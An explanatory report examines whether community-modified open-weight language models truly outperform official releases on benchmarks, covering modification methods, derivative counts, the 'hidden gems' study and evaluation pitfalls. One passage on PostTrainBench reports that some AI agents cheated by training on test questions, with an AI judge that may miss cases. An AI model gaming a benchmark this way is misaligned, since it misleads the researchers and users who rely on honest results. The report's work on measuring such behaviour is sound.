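# Do community modifications of released language models improve their benchmark performance, and what would show it?

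## What outside developers change in a released model, and how models are scored

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, a long list of numbers set during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as files, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and publish the altered copy. Outside developers have published a very large number of altered copies, mostly on the website of the company Hugging Face, and some advertise higher test scores than the original model's. Comparing the published scores is not enough to show that an altered copy does score higher, or that a higher score means a more capable model, which is a separate question.

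### What the original developer publishes

Developers train a language model in stages. In the longest stage, the developer runs the model on a very large collection of web pages, books and code, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more probable. This produces the pretrained version, which holds most of the model's knowledge but only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. The developer then trains it further on sample conversations, people's preferences between competing answers, and tasks with checkable results. This produces the official instruction-tuned version, which is what most people mean when they name a model.

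Both are official releases. A model that somebody else makes from one of them is a derivative, and the model it was made from is its parent. A derivative can also become a parent. A pretrained version and all its descendants form a model tree.

Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make it open source, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, also asks for the data recipe. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with one. Outside developers can therefore change the weights freely but usually cannot look up what text produced them, which makes it hard to check whether the test questions were in the training data.

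### Five modifications of one model

The Chinese technology company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a model with roughly 27 billion weights, in August 2026. Suppose a developer downloads it and wants to make it better at mathematics.

The most thorough method is a full fine-tune, which can change all 27 billion weights. The developer collects, say, thirty thousand problems with worked solutions and feeds them through the model in small batches. After each batch, the training software adjusts every weight to make the worked solutions slightly more probable. In a common variant, the model generates its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and the update makes the successful attempts more probable. Both versions produce a new set of files as large as the old one. Training takes far more memory than running the model because the software also has to store a correction and a record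 of past corrections for each weight. A typical set-up needs about 16 bytes per weight, or more than 400 gigabytes in total.

Few hobbyists have that much, so many train an adapter instead, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's weights are stored in large tables called matrices. A matrix W with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, for example, holds 25 million numbers. The developer freezes W and adds two thin matrices, B (5,000 rows by 16 columns) and A (16 rows by 5,000 columns). The model then computes with W + BA in place of W, and training changes only A and B, which together hold 160,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. The developer can publish A and B as a small file for users to load on top of the parent model, or add the product BA to W permanently.

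Distillation means training a model on examples written by a stronger model. Our developer sends the thirty thousand problems to a stronger model, perhaps discards the solutions with a wrong final answer, and fine-tunes Qwen3.8-27B on the rest. The training may be a full fine-tune or an adapter, so a distilled model often falls under two of these headings, and anyone who sorts derivatives by type has to decide how to count it.

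Quantisation is instead meant to make a model small enough to run on modest hardware. The developer rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits, without trying to change the model's knowledge. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes; at four bits, it takes up about 13.5, plus a little overhead. Rounding loses information, so the natural hope is to keep any drop in performance very small, not to improve performance. People commonly share quantised models in GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own machine. The programmer Willison (2026), in *64 posts tagged “qwen”*, describes using Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop.

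A merge needs no training either. Suppose a second developer has fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on code. Anyone can combine that model's weights with those of the mathematics fine-tune, position by position, hoping the result will be good at both subjects. The simplest method is to average each pair of weights. The two models must have the same shape, and in practice they nearly always share an ancestor. Because merging takes little computation, one person can produce dozens of merges with slightly different proportions.

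These steps accumulate. A student might download a four-bit version of a merge of two fine-tunes, one of them distilled from a stronger model. The file's parent is the merge, and Alibaba's release is three steps back from the file. If the file scores well, the score alone doesn't show which step was responsible.

### From an answer to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and the usual score is the percentage that a model gets right. How a program marks an answer depends on the kind of question.

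An evaluator can mark a multiple-choice question in two ways. Suppose the question asks which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere: (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon or (D) carbon dioxide. The evaluator can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the four letters as its next output and take the highest, without letting the model write anything. Or the evaluator can let the model write a reply and have a program search it for a letter. The two methods can disagree. For example, a model that replies "nitrogen" is correct but may get no mark from a program that looks for a B. Random guessing earns 25% on average, so a score of 30% on such a test is little evidence that the model knows the answers.

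In a mathematics item, the model might have to count the whole numbers from 1 to 99 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. It writes out its reasoning and finishes with a number, which a program extracts and compares with the stored answer, 40. The reasoning isn't marked, so a model can get no marks for sound work with a slip in the last line, or full marks for a bad argument that happens to end in 40.

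In an agent task, which takes longer, the evaluator gives the model a software project and a report of a bug in it. The model works through an agent harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools. The model outputs a command such as "open this file", the harness carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model signals that it is finished or time runs out. The evaluator then runs a set of tests on the repaired code, and the task counts as solved if they pass. The score depends on both the model and the harness, so careful comparisons use the same harness for every model. DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, does this. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 69% of the DeepSWE tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70%.

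With all three, a model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, because software normally picks each fragment of text at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the model assigns. Evaluators therefore report pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the questions. To estimate it, they let the model try each question n times, divide the number of correct attempts c by n, and average these fractions over the benchmark. If a model succeeds on three of four attempts at one question and one of four at another, its estimated pass@1 over the two questions is (3/4 + 1/4)/2, or 50%.

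Some developers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which generally increases with k. If a model has a 25% chance on each independent attempt at a question, its chance of at least one success in four is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Comparing a derivative's pass@4 with the official release's pass@1 could therefore show a gain of 43 percentage points on that question even if the two models had identical weights.

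### How many derivatives exist, and who uses them

Hugging Face regularly publishes counts of what is on its site, the Hub. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen. The count was 151,448 in the summer report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, with 180 to 210 new ones arriving every day. According to 凤凰网's account of the fall report, the Hub had more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives at the end of November 2026, out of more than three million public models. That total includes models for speech, images, robotics and search as well as language models.

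These totals depend heavily on the counting rule. Hugging Face noted in the spring that its count of 113,000 would exceed 200,000 if it included every model that uploaders had tagged "Qwen". Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, a figure that Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, took from a company statement. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compared that claim with Hugging Face's 151,448 and pointed out that the Hub's download figures exclude private deployments and models distributed elsewhere, such as through Alibaba's own platform, ModelScope. Nobody has a complete register of derivatives from which to draw a sample.

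Most models on the Hub have hardly any users. In Hugging Face's summer count, restated in theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories (the folders in which the Hub keeps models) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. In the spring report, only about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads. The Hub grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models between January and August, but even if every new model had stayed under 200 downloads, that growth would have raised the share only to about 59%. Hugging Face must have counted differently in the two reports. Both counts still show that almost nobody has tried a large share of the models.

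Many derivatives are not attempts to improve anything. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the summer report, mentions 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which the Qwen team published 54. The makers of these conversions wanted the model to fit on a home computer. If all of the conversions are in the derivative count, they make up nearly a fifth of it. Other uploads are presumably one-off experiments. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, tracks meaningful fine-tunes by counting only derivatives with more than five downloads. The need for even this very low threshold suggests that many derivatives are hardly used.

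*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) compiles the download history of 851,000 models on the Hub from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face, drawing on this research, reports that developers without a company or institution behind them accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups in this period concentrated on quantising, adapting and redistributing other people's models. Derivatives matter because many people run versions that the original developer never made or tested, but their use is concentrated on a small number of these versions. The average derivative is therefore very different from the one a user is likely to encounter, and a study of one could easily produce the opposite result from a study of the other.

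### Who needs the answer

A teacher who wants a mathematics tutor on a school laptop can take an official release or search through many modified versions. Trying them out takes evenings, and download counts are a weak guide, since popular models are often not the best ones. The search is worthwhile if modified versions are reliably better at tutoring. If they improve only on benchmarks, the teacher should take the official release, or a quantised copy if the laptop has too little memory. One reason to search is the claim in Hugging Face's spring report that fine-tuning and adaptation to a task often rapidly narrow the gap between small models and the leading ones, but the report gives no scores to support this.

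People who judge a model's capability on the day of its release, such as a company's safety staff or a government institute, test the official version because it is the only one that exists. But nobody can recall weights once they are public, and a popular family may gain some two hundred new derivatives within a day. If outside modification adds a good deal of real ability, the release-day result will understate the ability of the models people are running half a year later. If it mostly inflates scores, an evaluator who allows generously for future improvement will overstate the danger, and may hold back a model for no good reason. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, its pair of models with public weights, and fine-tuned them before release to estimate how capable a skilled outsider could make them.

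## Choosing the claim to test and the model to compare against

The statement that modified versions outperform the official release can mean that the typical derivative scores higher, that the best derivative does, or that a derivative built for one skill does so on that skill. Some of these claims can be true of a collection of derivatives while others are false, so people can truthfully report either a gain or a loss from the same collection. Suppose an official release scores 60% on a broad benchmark and 65% on its coding questions, and outside developers publish five derivatives that score 40, 50, 55, 58 and 66% overall. The average derivative is about six points worse than the official release, and the best is six points better. The one that scores 55% might be a coding specialist that gets 72% of the coding questions right, seven points better than the official release.

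Which claim to test depends on who is asking. Someone who downloads a derivative more or less at random needs to know the typical score. A teacher looking for a mathematics tutor needs to know how models built for mathematics score. A safety evaluator needs to know how the best derivative scores, perhaps the best at one dangerous skill.

The best-derivative claim is also the easiest to satisfy. A new upload can raise the best score in a model tree but cannot lower it, so in a large enough tree some derivative will almost certainly come out ahead, if only by luck. The size of the lead is therefore more informative than the fact that there is one, and it matters whether a user could have identified the winning model beforehand.

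### Pretrained or instruction-tuned baseline

Testing any of the three claims requires a baseline, and a model tree usually offers at least two: the pretrained version and the official instruction-tuned version. The choice can determine whether a fine-tune counts as an improvement. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents four small pretrained models (two from the Qwen3 family, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) and seven benchmarks. For each of the 28 pairs, the agent had ten hours on a single GPU to fine-tune the model for that benchmark. The pretrained versions averaged 7.5%, the fine-tunes by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, and the official instruction-tuned versions averaged 51.1%. That agent's fine-tunes therefore scored 15.7 points above the pretrained versions but 27.9 points below the official instruction-tuned ones.

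Much of a fine-tune's gain over the pretrained version may not be new ability. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the pretrained versions averaged 8.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Rank and colleagues explain that such models often know the answer but write it in a form the marking program does not accept, and they expected agents to climb from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily by teaching the right format. They also showed the pretrained versions a few worked examples, without the usual conversation formatting or any training. This raised their average across the tests to 18.1% and cut the best agent's lead to 5.1 points. Nearly all of the remaining lead came from function calling, where a model has to write a correctly formed request to a piece of software. The fine-tunes scored 75.9% on that test and the pretrained versions 1.7%. On school mathematics and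 Python programming, the pretrained versions with examples did better than the fine-tunes.

Agents had become much better at this task by November. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents whose fine-tunes averaged 39.0% on the same 28 pairs, 31.5 points above the pretrained versions and 12.1 below the official instruction-tuned ones. None of these fine-tunes is a community upload, so the figures do not measure how well hobbyists do, but any derivative of a pretrained version raises the same comparison problem.

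The pretrained version is occasionally the harder one to beat. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions across 16 models, counting a question as solved if any of twenty attempts was right. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the pretrained Llama3-70B solved 90.8% without worked examples, while its official instruction-tuned version solved about 58%, a gap of 32.7 points. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the pretrained version solved 95.4% and the instruction-tuned version 91.5%. The instruction-tuned version can therefore presumably do the arithmetic, and its low score without examples probably has more to do with the prompt or the marking than with ability.

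The comparison was also uneven. The software started the pretrained version's attempts from different likely first fragments, which guarantees some variety, but drew the official version's attempts at random. Munjal and colleagues leave the matched comparison to future work. Their result is weak evidence that pretrained models reason better, but it is a good reason to score both official versions before deciding which one a derivative has to beat.

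The main comparison should be with whichever official version does best, since a user can download that one as easily as the derivative. The pretrained version's score is still worth reporting because it shows how much all the later training added in total. A third comparison, with the derivative's parent, shows whether the last modification helped. The parent may be a specialised official version, such as Alibaba's coding version of Qwen2.5-7B. A coding derivative that beats only the general-purpose version has not beaten the official release that a programmer would choose.

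### Two thousand models from four trees

In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, published in January 2026, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen ran a large test of the best-derivative claim. They asked whether people download official versions because those are the best models available, in which case no obscure model should beat them. They called a model a "hidden gem" if it was outside the top 1% of its tree by downloads, was inside the top 1% by score, and scored higher than every model in the most-downloaded 1%.

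The team took the 300 most downloaded fine-tunes and 100 others at random from each of four model trees, plus the same numbers of adapters where enough existed. Many files failed to download or run, which left 2,026 models: 479 in the Qwen2.5-3B tree, 650 in the Qwen2.5-7B tree, 280 in the Mistral-7B tree and 617 in the Llama-3.1-8B tree.

Every model answered 2,500 questions, 500 drawn at random from each of five benchmarks. ARC-Challenge tests school science, Winogrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. MBPP asks for short Python programs, and GSM8K consists of math word problems. The software always chose the most probable next piece of text, so a model gave the same answer to a question every time. Some models did better with the system prompt (the standing instructions that come with a model)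 and some without it, so the team tried both settings and kept each model's better score on each benchmark.

*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* labels its baseline "Base", which the project page defines as the most popular official model in the tree. Most researchers use the word for the pretrained version, but here it can mean either a pretrained or an instruction-tuned model. For the smaller Qwen tree, the paper refers to the instruction-tuned version. The comparison is therefore with the model people download most, which is a much harder test than beating a pretrained model.

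The table gives the official version's score in per cent, then the best derivative's, then the gain in percentage points.

| Model tree | ARC-Challenge | Winogrande | MMLU | MBPP | GSM8K | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.3 → 84.1 (+4.8) | 66.0 → 67.1 (+1.1) | 65.5 → 67.8 (+2.3) | 68.6 → 73.3 (+4.7) | 83.5 → 89.0 (+5.5) | 71.6 → 73.2 (+1.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.0 → 91.1 (+1.1) | 67.1 → 72.5 (+5.4) | 71.3 → 73.9 (+2.6) | 80.9 → 82.1 (+1.2) | 89.7 → 92.1 (+2.4) | 78.3 → 79.1 (+0.8) |
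| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 81.8 (+7.2) | 56.4 → 66.9 (+10.5) | 56.6 → 66.2 (+9.6) | 47.0 → 58.8 (+11.8) | 40.6 → 80.7 (+40.1) | 55.6 → 69.6 (+14.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9 → 86.0 (+5.1) | 59.7 → 67.1 (+7.4) | 64.1 → 71.6 (+7.5) | 65.6 → 68.8 (+3.2) | 83.2 → 96.0 (+12.8) | 71.3 → 74.7 (+3.4) |

In all 24 comparisons, at least one derivative beat the official version, but the gains vary widely. A gain of 0.8 points on 2,500 questions is 20 more correct answers, and luck could account for some or all of it because the winner is the top scorer among 650 models on those same questions. Luck is much less likely to explain a gain of 14 points, which is 350 more correct answers.

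Each cell in the table reports the best model for that cell, so a row does not describe a single model. In the Llama tree, the gains of the best model on each of the five benchmarks average 7.2 points, but the best model over all the questions gained only 3.4. In both Qwen trees, the average single-benchmark gain is also more than twice the overall gain. To get the larger gains, a user would have to keep a separate model for each kind of task and know in advance which one to use.

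Finding those models would have been difficult. Kahana and colleagues checked the 24 winning entries' own pages for performance scores. Nineteen had no scores at all, and three had scores only for South-East Asian languages. A search of the descriptions could have turned up only the other two. One was the Llama mathematics winner, made by the chip company Nvidia, which had a GSM8K score on its page. The other was a Qwen fine-tune with published results for Fortran, although the test was in Python.

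### A random pick from the same trees

The paper's main technical contribution is a method for finding good derivatives without testing every model in full. To show that the method works, Kahana and colleagues compared it with choosing a model at random and with taking the official version. They don't emphasize the results for these two baselines, but they are good evidence on the claim about the typical derivative.

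| Model tree | Models tested | Random pick | Official version | Best derivative | Official version's rank | Share of models above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 479 | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 56.5 | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 650 | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 30 | 4.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 280 | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 62 | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 617 | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 41 | 6.5% |

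The random-pick scores, averaged over 100 draws, are 12.8, 18.4, 12.5 and 11.2 points below the official version's. So in three of the four trees, the average derivative loses far more than the best one gains.

The last column shows the share of other models that scored higher than the official version, calculated from its rank. For example, if the official version ranks 30th of 650 models, 29 of the other 649 scored higher, or 4.5%. The share ranges from roughly 5% to 22% across the four trees and is about 9% for all the models together. The calculation assumes that the ranking covered every model in the listed pools. If it did, a random pick should rank halfway down its pool on average, and in three trees the average was within a few places of the middle. In the Llama tree the average rank was 271, while the middle of 617 is 309, so the ranking may have covered only about 540 models. In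 that case, the share there would be about 7% instead of 6.5%.

A few broken models that score close to zero can pull down an average, so the ranks are a useful second check. At most 22% of models rank above the official version, so the median derivative must also be below it in every tree. Kahana and colleagues add that the great majority of models were more than 10% worse than the best one. In the Qwen trees, the best derivative is barely ahead of the official version, so most of the others must be well behind the official version.

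This does not show that most attempts to raise benchmark scores fail, because many of the developers had other goals. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an adapter meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct sound more like a person. Its makers kept the adapter small to disturb the model's other abilities as little as possible, and they expected a slight loss on benchmarks. The average over six tests fell from 23.57 to 22.37, with by far the largest drop on a test of following exact instructions. A survey of derivatives would count this as one more model below the official version, even though it may be a success for a developer who wanted a friendlier chatbot. To find out how often people succeed at raising scores, a researcher would have to sort the models by declared purpose before testing them.

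The sample does not represent everything on Hugging Face either. Up to three quarters of the selected models were the most downloaded in their trees, whereas the typical upload has almost no users. The team also dropped files that would not run, which raises the average. Of the 1,600 full fine-tunes it selected, 1,208 remained. If the rest of the site resembles this sample, a randomly chosen upload would have roughly a one-in-four chance of not working.

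Other limitations affect all the results. The four families date from 2023 and 2024, and Alibaba, for example, has since moved from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.8. The software stopped each answer after 512 tokens (the text fragments that a model produces) in mathematics and coding, and after 50 in the other three benchmarks. A derivative trained to reason at length would often reach the limit before giving its answer, and so score zero on a question it could solve. This probably understates the performance of some derivatives, perhaps including some that would have won. Keeping the better of two prompt settings instead favours the derivatives, because the official version gets one extra chance while each of several hundred competitors also gets one, and only the best of them is counted. The paper also reports no check for contamination, which matters particularly for the gains in mathematics.

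### Derivatives built for one skill

The single-benchmark columns in the Kahana study only come close to testing the third claim, because the researchers identified each winner by its score, regardless of what its maker intended. Some winners are plainly specialists, such as Nvidia's mathematics model and the mathematics fine-tune of Qwen2.5-3B that scored 89.0% on GSM8K, almost as high as the official version of the model more than twice its size. Others may have won on a benchmark their makers weren't targeting. We also can't tell from the winners how many mathematics fine-tunes failed to improve at mathematics.

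PostTrainBench is better suited to the question because the target is fixed before training starts. Rank and colleagues highlight three cases in which an agent's fine-tune beat the official instruction-tuned version. On function calling, a fine-tune of Gemma-3-4B scored 89% against the official version's 67%, and one of SmolLM3-3B scored 91% against 84%, even though SmolLM3's developers had trained it to use tools. On GPQA, a Gemma fine-tune scored 33% against 31%, a difference of about nine questions out of 448. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions. An AI judge examined every run, and any run it caught cheating was given the pretrained version's score instead, but the researchers acknowledge that the judge can miss cases.

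The function-calling results are impressive because they took only ten hours on one GPU, far less compute than an official training run. But Rank and colleagues point out that the official developers were also at a disadvantage, because they had to produce one model that could also converse, write code, work in several languages and refuse dangerous requests. A specialized model can lose all of those abilities without scoring lower on the one benchmark used for the comparison.

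Even so, targeting a single benchmark was usually not enough to match the official versions. The later *TrainExplorer* results cover all seven benchmarks, and each fine-tune again had only one target. The system's fine-tunes averaged 92.0% on function calling, against 85.0% for the official versions, and two other systems reached 94.4% and 96.8%. On the other six benchmarks, no system in the comparison matched the official average. *TrainExplorer*'s smallest gap was in science, with 31.8% on GPQA against 36.2%, and its largest was in creative writing, with 34.7% against 70.2%. Function calling is most likely the exception because it rewards an exact output format, which a model can learn from a modest number of examples. A claim about specialised derivatives therefore has to specify the skill, since success at one skill is weak evidence of success at another.

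### Why the Mistral tree gained so much more

The best Mistral derivative gained 14.0 points overall, while the best Qwen derivatives gained 1.6 and 0.8. Mistral's larger gain can't be explained by more attempts, because its pool of derivatives was the smallest of the four. A better explanation is that the official Mistral version left a lot of room for improvement.

*Mistral 7B* (2023) describes the instruction-tuned version of the model as "a simple and preliminary demonstration" that the pretrained model is easy to fine-tune. Mistral AI trained it on public datasets, with no proprietary data or special techniques, and the company's *Announcing Mistral 7B* presents it in the same modest terms. Alibaba's tuning of Qwen2.5 was far more extensive. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes training on millions of examples, including many in mathematics and coding, followed by two stages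 of reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outputs). An outside developer with a good set of mathematics problems was therefore adding something new to Mistral's model, but repeating work Alibaba had already done on Qwen2.5.

The scores fit this account. Mistral's largest gain by far was in mathematics, where the official version solved only 40.6% of the word problems and the best derivative solved 80.7%. Since mathematics makes up a fifth of the questions, a gain of that size adds eight points to the overall score. The best derivatives also improved by 7 to 12 points on the other four benchmarks. The Mistral tree had the largest share of models above the official version, so its result does not depend on one exceptional model. Even against a weak official version, the typical derivative was not an improvement, since a random pick from the tree scored 12.5 points lower.

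Evidence from other tests is consistent but more limited. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a benchmark of Polish exam questions, compared nine models before and after instruction tuning. Only Mistral-7B-v0.1 got worse, by 1.77 points, while Llama-3.1-8B improved by 3.20. But Polish exams are a narrow test, and a later Mistral version, v0.3, improved by 0.67.

Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025), in *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, found a similar pattern on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which developers submitted their own models. They tracked the best derivative so far of each popular model, excluding merges because a merge's improvement could not be credited to a single ancestor. The best derivatives of Mistral 7B and Llama 1 eventually improved on the originals by about 15%. Derivatives of Microsoft's Phi 3 hardly improved on it at all. The researchers suggest that Microsoft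 had already optimised the model about as far as possible, but also note that it attracted less interest. For most models, the improvements slowed after about a month.

This support is only partly independent. Four of the leaderboard's six benchmarks are also among the five in the Kahana study, so any leaked test questions could have inflated both sets of results. The baseline is also a problem, because Meta never published an instruction-tuned version of Llama 1. Llama 1's derivatives could be compared only with a pretrained model, so some of their 15% gain is the ordinary effect of teaching a model to follow instructions.

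If the weak official version is the main reason for Mistral's large gain, outside developers were mostly catching up with what other companies had already achieved. The four official versions in the Kahana study range from 55.6% to 78.3%, while the best derivatives range only from 69.6% to 79.1%. The best of the 280 models in the Mistral tree still scored two points below the official version of Qwen2.5-3B, a model less than half Mistral's size and about a year newer. Someone using Mistral's official version would therefore have gained more by switching to Qwen2.5-3B than to any Mistral derivative.

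## Scoring both models under the same conditions

Whether a fine-tune beats its parent can depend on how the evaluator runs the test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus compared Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with DeepSWE-preview, a fine-tune of it for programming. Both models attempted SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public software projects, ten times in the same harness. The researchers used two temperature settings, which control how often a model picks something other than the most probable next token. At the temperatures that the models' developers recommend, the fine-tune solved 34.4% of the tasks and the parent 23.9%. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token, the fine-tune solved 19.2% and the parent 22.3%.

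An evaluator who set both temperatures to zero to be fair would therefore conclude that the fine-tuning did harm, while a user who followed the developers' instructions would see a gain of 10.5 points. For a fair comparison, the questions, marking program, token limit, number of attempts and hardware should be identical, but the temperature and prompt format should suit each model, provided that the evaluator takes equal care in choosing them for both.

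### Prompts, worked examples and marking

A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. Developers train an instruction-tuned model with one template and publish that template with the weights. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested mathematics models with and without their templates, and the instruction-tuned models consistently lost accuracy without them. Testing a fine-tune with its own template and its parent with no template or the wrong one therefore produces a false gain. The usual sign of this error is that the parent scores well below the figure its developer published.

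The instructions given to the models can also affect the comparison. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measures how much models gain from reasoning step by step, using two baselines, a prompt that requests an immediate answer and a set-up that forces one. On MATH-500, a 500-question mathematics test, switching baselines reversed which of two models had gained more in 21% of pairs. Changing only the template reversed the order in 4% to 8% of pairs. A model may reason even when the prompt requests a direct answer, which raises its baseline and shrinks its apparent gain. An evaluator can catch this by reading some of the parent's answers.

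Both models also need the same number of worked examples in the prompt. Judging by the instruction-tuned Llama3-70B scores above, a fine-tune tested with eight examples could appear to gain more than 30 points over a parent tested with none. Even when the number of examples matches, the parent should be scored both with and without them, which can help show how much of the gap is due to formatting.

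Marking the same answers twice is another way to separate formatting from ability. A strict program accepts an answer only inside the required tags, while a lenient one also accepts it elsewhere in the response. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses this method and attributes most of the gain from a short training run to formatting. When the researchers trained for 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and strict accuracy reached the same level. The model had become better at solving the problems, but strict marking alone would have made the improvement look much larger.

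Unanswered questions can also distort a comparison. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave factual questions to the official instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and to a distilled model that another company, DeepSeek, had made from the same model family. The official version gave no usable answer to 2,492 questions, and the distilled one to only 76. On the questions both answered, the official version was 17.4% accurate and the distilled one 17.5%. The distilled model would score higher just by guessing more often. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user, so evaluators should report the number of unanswered questions next to the score.

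### Token limits, temperature and random variation

Developers test reasoning models under very different token limits, ranging from 3,000 to 32,768 in the settings that Hochlehnert and colleagues collected. If the parent runs under a low limit and the fine-tune under a high one, the difference in scores partly reflects the limit. A low limit for both, as in the Kahana study, is also unfair to whichever model writes longer answers. Evaluators can address this by giving both models the same generous limit and counting the answers that reach it.

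The same problem arises in agent tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in one harness, OpenCode, than in two others. In 34 attempts, OpenCode stopped because a response reached its maximum length, and 33 of those attempts failed. Liu and Han then ran each of the 73 tasks affected in their first round of runs twice under the old length limit and twice under a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which suggests that the old limit caused some of the failures, though chance could still explain a rise of that size (p = 0.076).

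Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested nine models at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and some scores changed by up to 15 points. They recommend finding the best temperature for each model and keeping it fixed across benchmarks. The search should use questions outside the test and be as thorough for the parent as for the derivative. A report that gives a tuned temperature for the derivative and a default for the parent is a warning sign.

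A model's score changes from run to run even when every setting is fixed. Software makes its random choices from a starting number called a seed, and a new seed produces different answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran their nine models with twenty seeds each on AIME'24, a competition paper of 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, and a model's score could vary by as much as 15 points. Comparing one run of the parent with the best of several runs of the fine-tune can therefore easily produce a false gain. Published scores should include the number of runs and the spread of their scores.

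Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this variation. In the experiment at the start of this section, Qwen3-32B's ten runs at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) reports that no model gave consistent outputs at supposedly deterministic settings. Outputs vary because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on what else the chip is processing. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference decides between them. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task. The runs matched for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed,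 while the second searched more widely and solved the task.

Hardware and numerical precision can change a model's score. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, moving one model between five computing clusters changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Precision matters most when one of the models is quantised. If a developer compares a fine-tune stored at 16 bits per weight with a four-bit copy of the parent, any accuracy the parent lost to rounding will look like a benefit of fine-tuning. Scoring the parent at 16 bits as well would reveal the error.

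### Published gains that others measured again

Several teams have used reinforcement learning to further train a small reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and have announced large gains in mathematics. They used different evaluation software and averaged over 5 to 64 attempts per question. Hochlehnert and colleagues rescored these models on one type of rented machine, with the same software, suitable settings for each model and ten seeds for AIME'24. Tu and colleagues later ran their own tests, averaging 32 attempts per question under matched settings. The two sets of results differ by at most about three points on the models in this table.

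| Model, AIME'24 | Score its makers published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent (DeepSeek's distilled model) | – | 28.7% | – |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

Open-RS3's published score is 18 points above its parent's, but the two are only one point apart when scored under the same conditions. DeepScaleR kept an 8.3-point lead, and Hochlehnert and colleagues considered it the only one of these reinforcement-learning models with a robust improvement across benchmarks. Models that other teams trained on written-out reasoning from stronger models did better. For example, OpenThinker solved 30.5% of AIME'24, while its parent, the official instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, solved 12.3%.

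Tu and colleagues checked fourteen scores published by the makers of seven models. Eight were higher than the new measurements and six were lower, one of them by 6.4 points. This suggests inconsistent methods more than deliberate inflation, although six of the seven scores on AIME'24, the most prominent of these tests, were too high.

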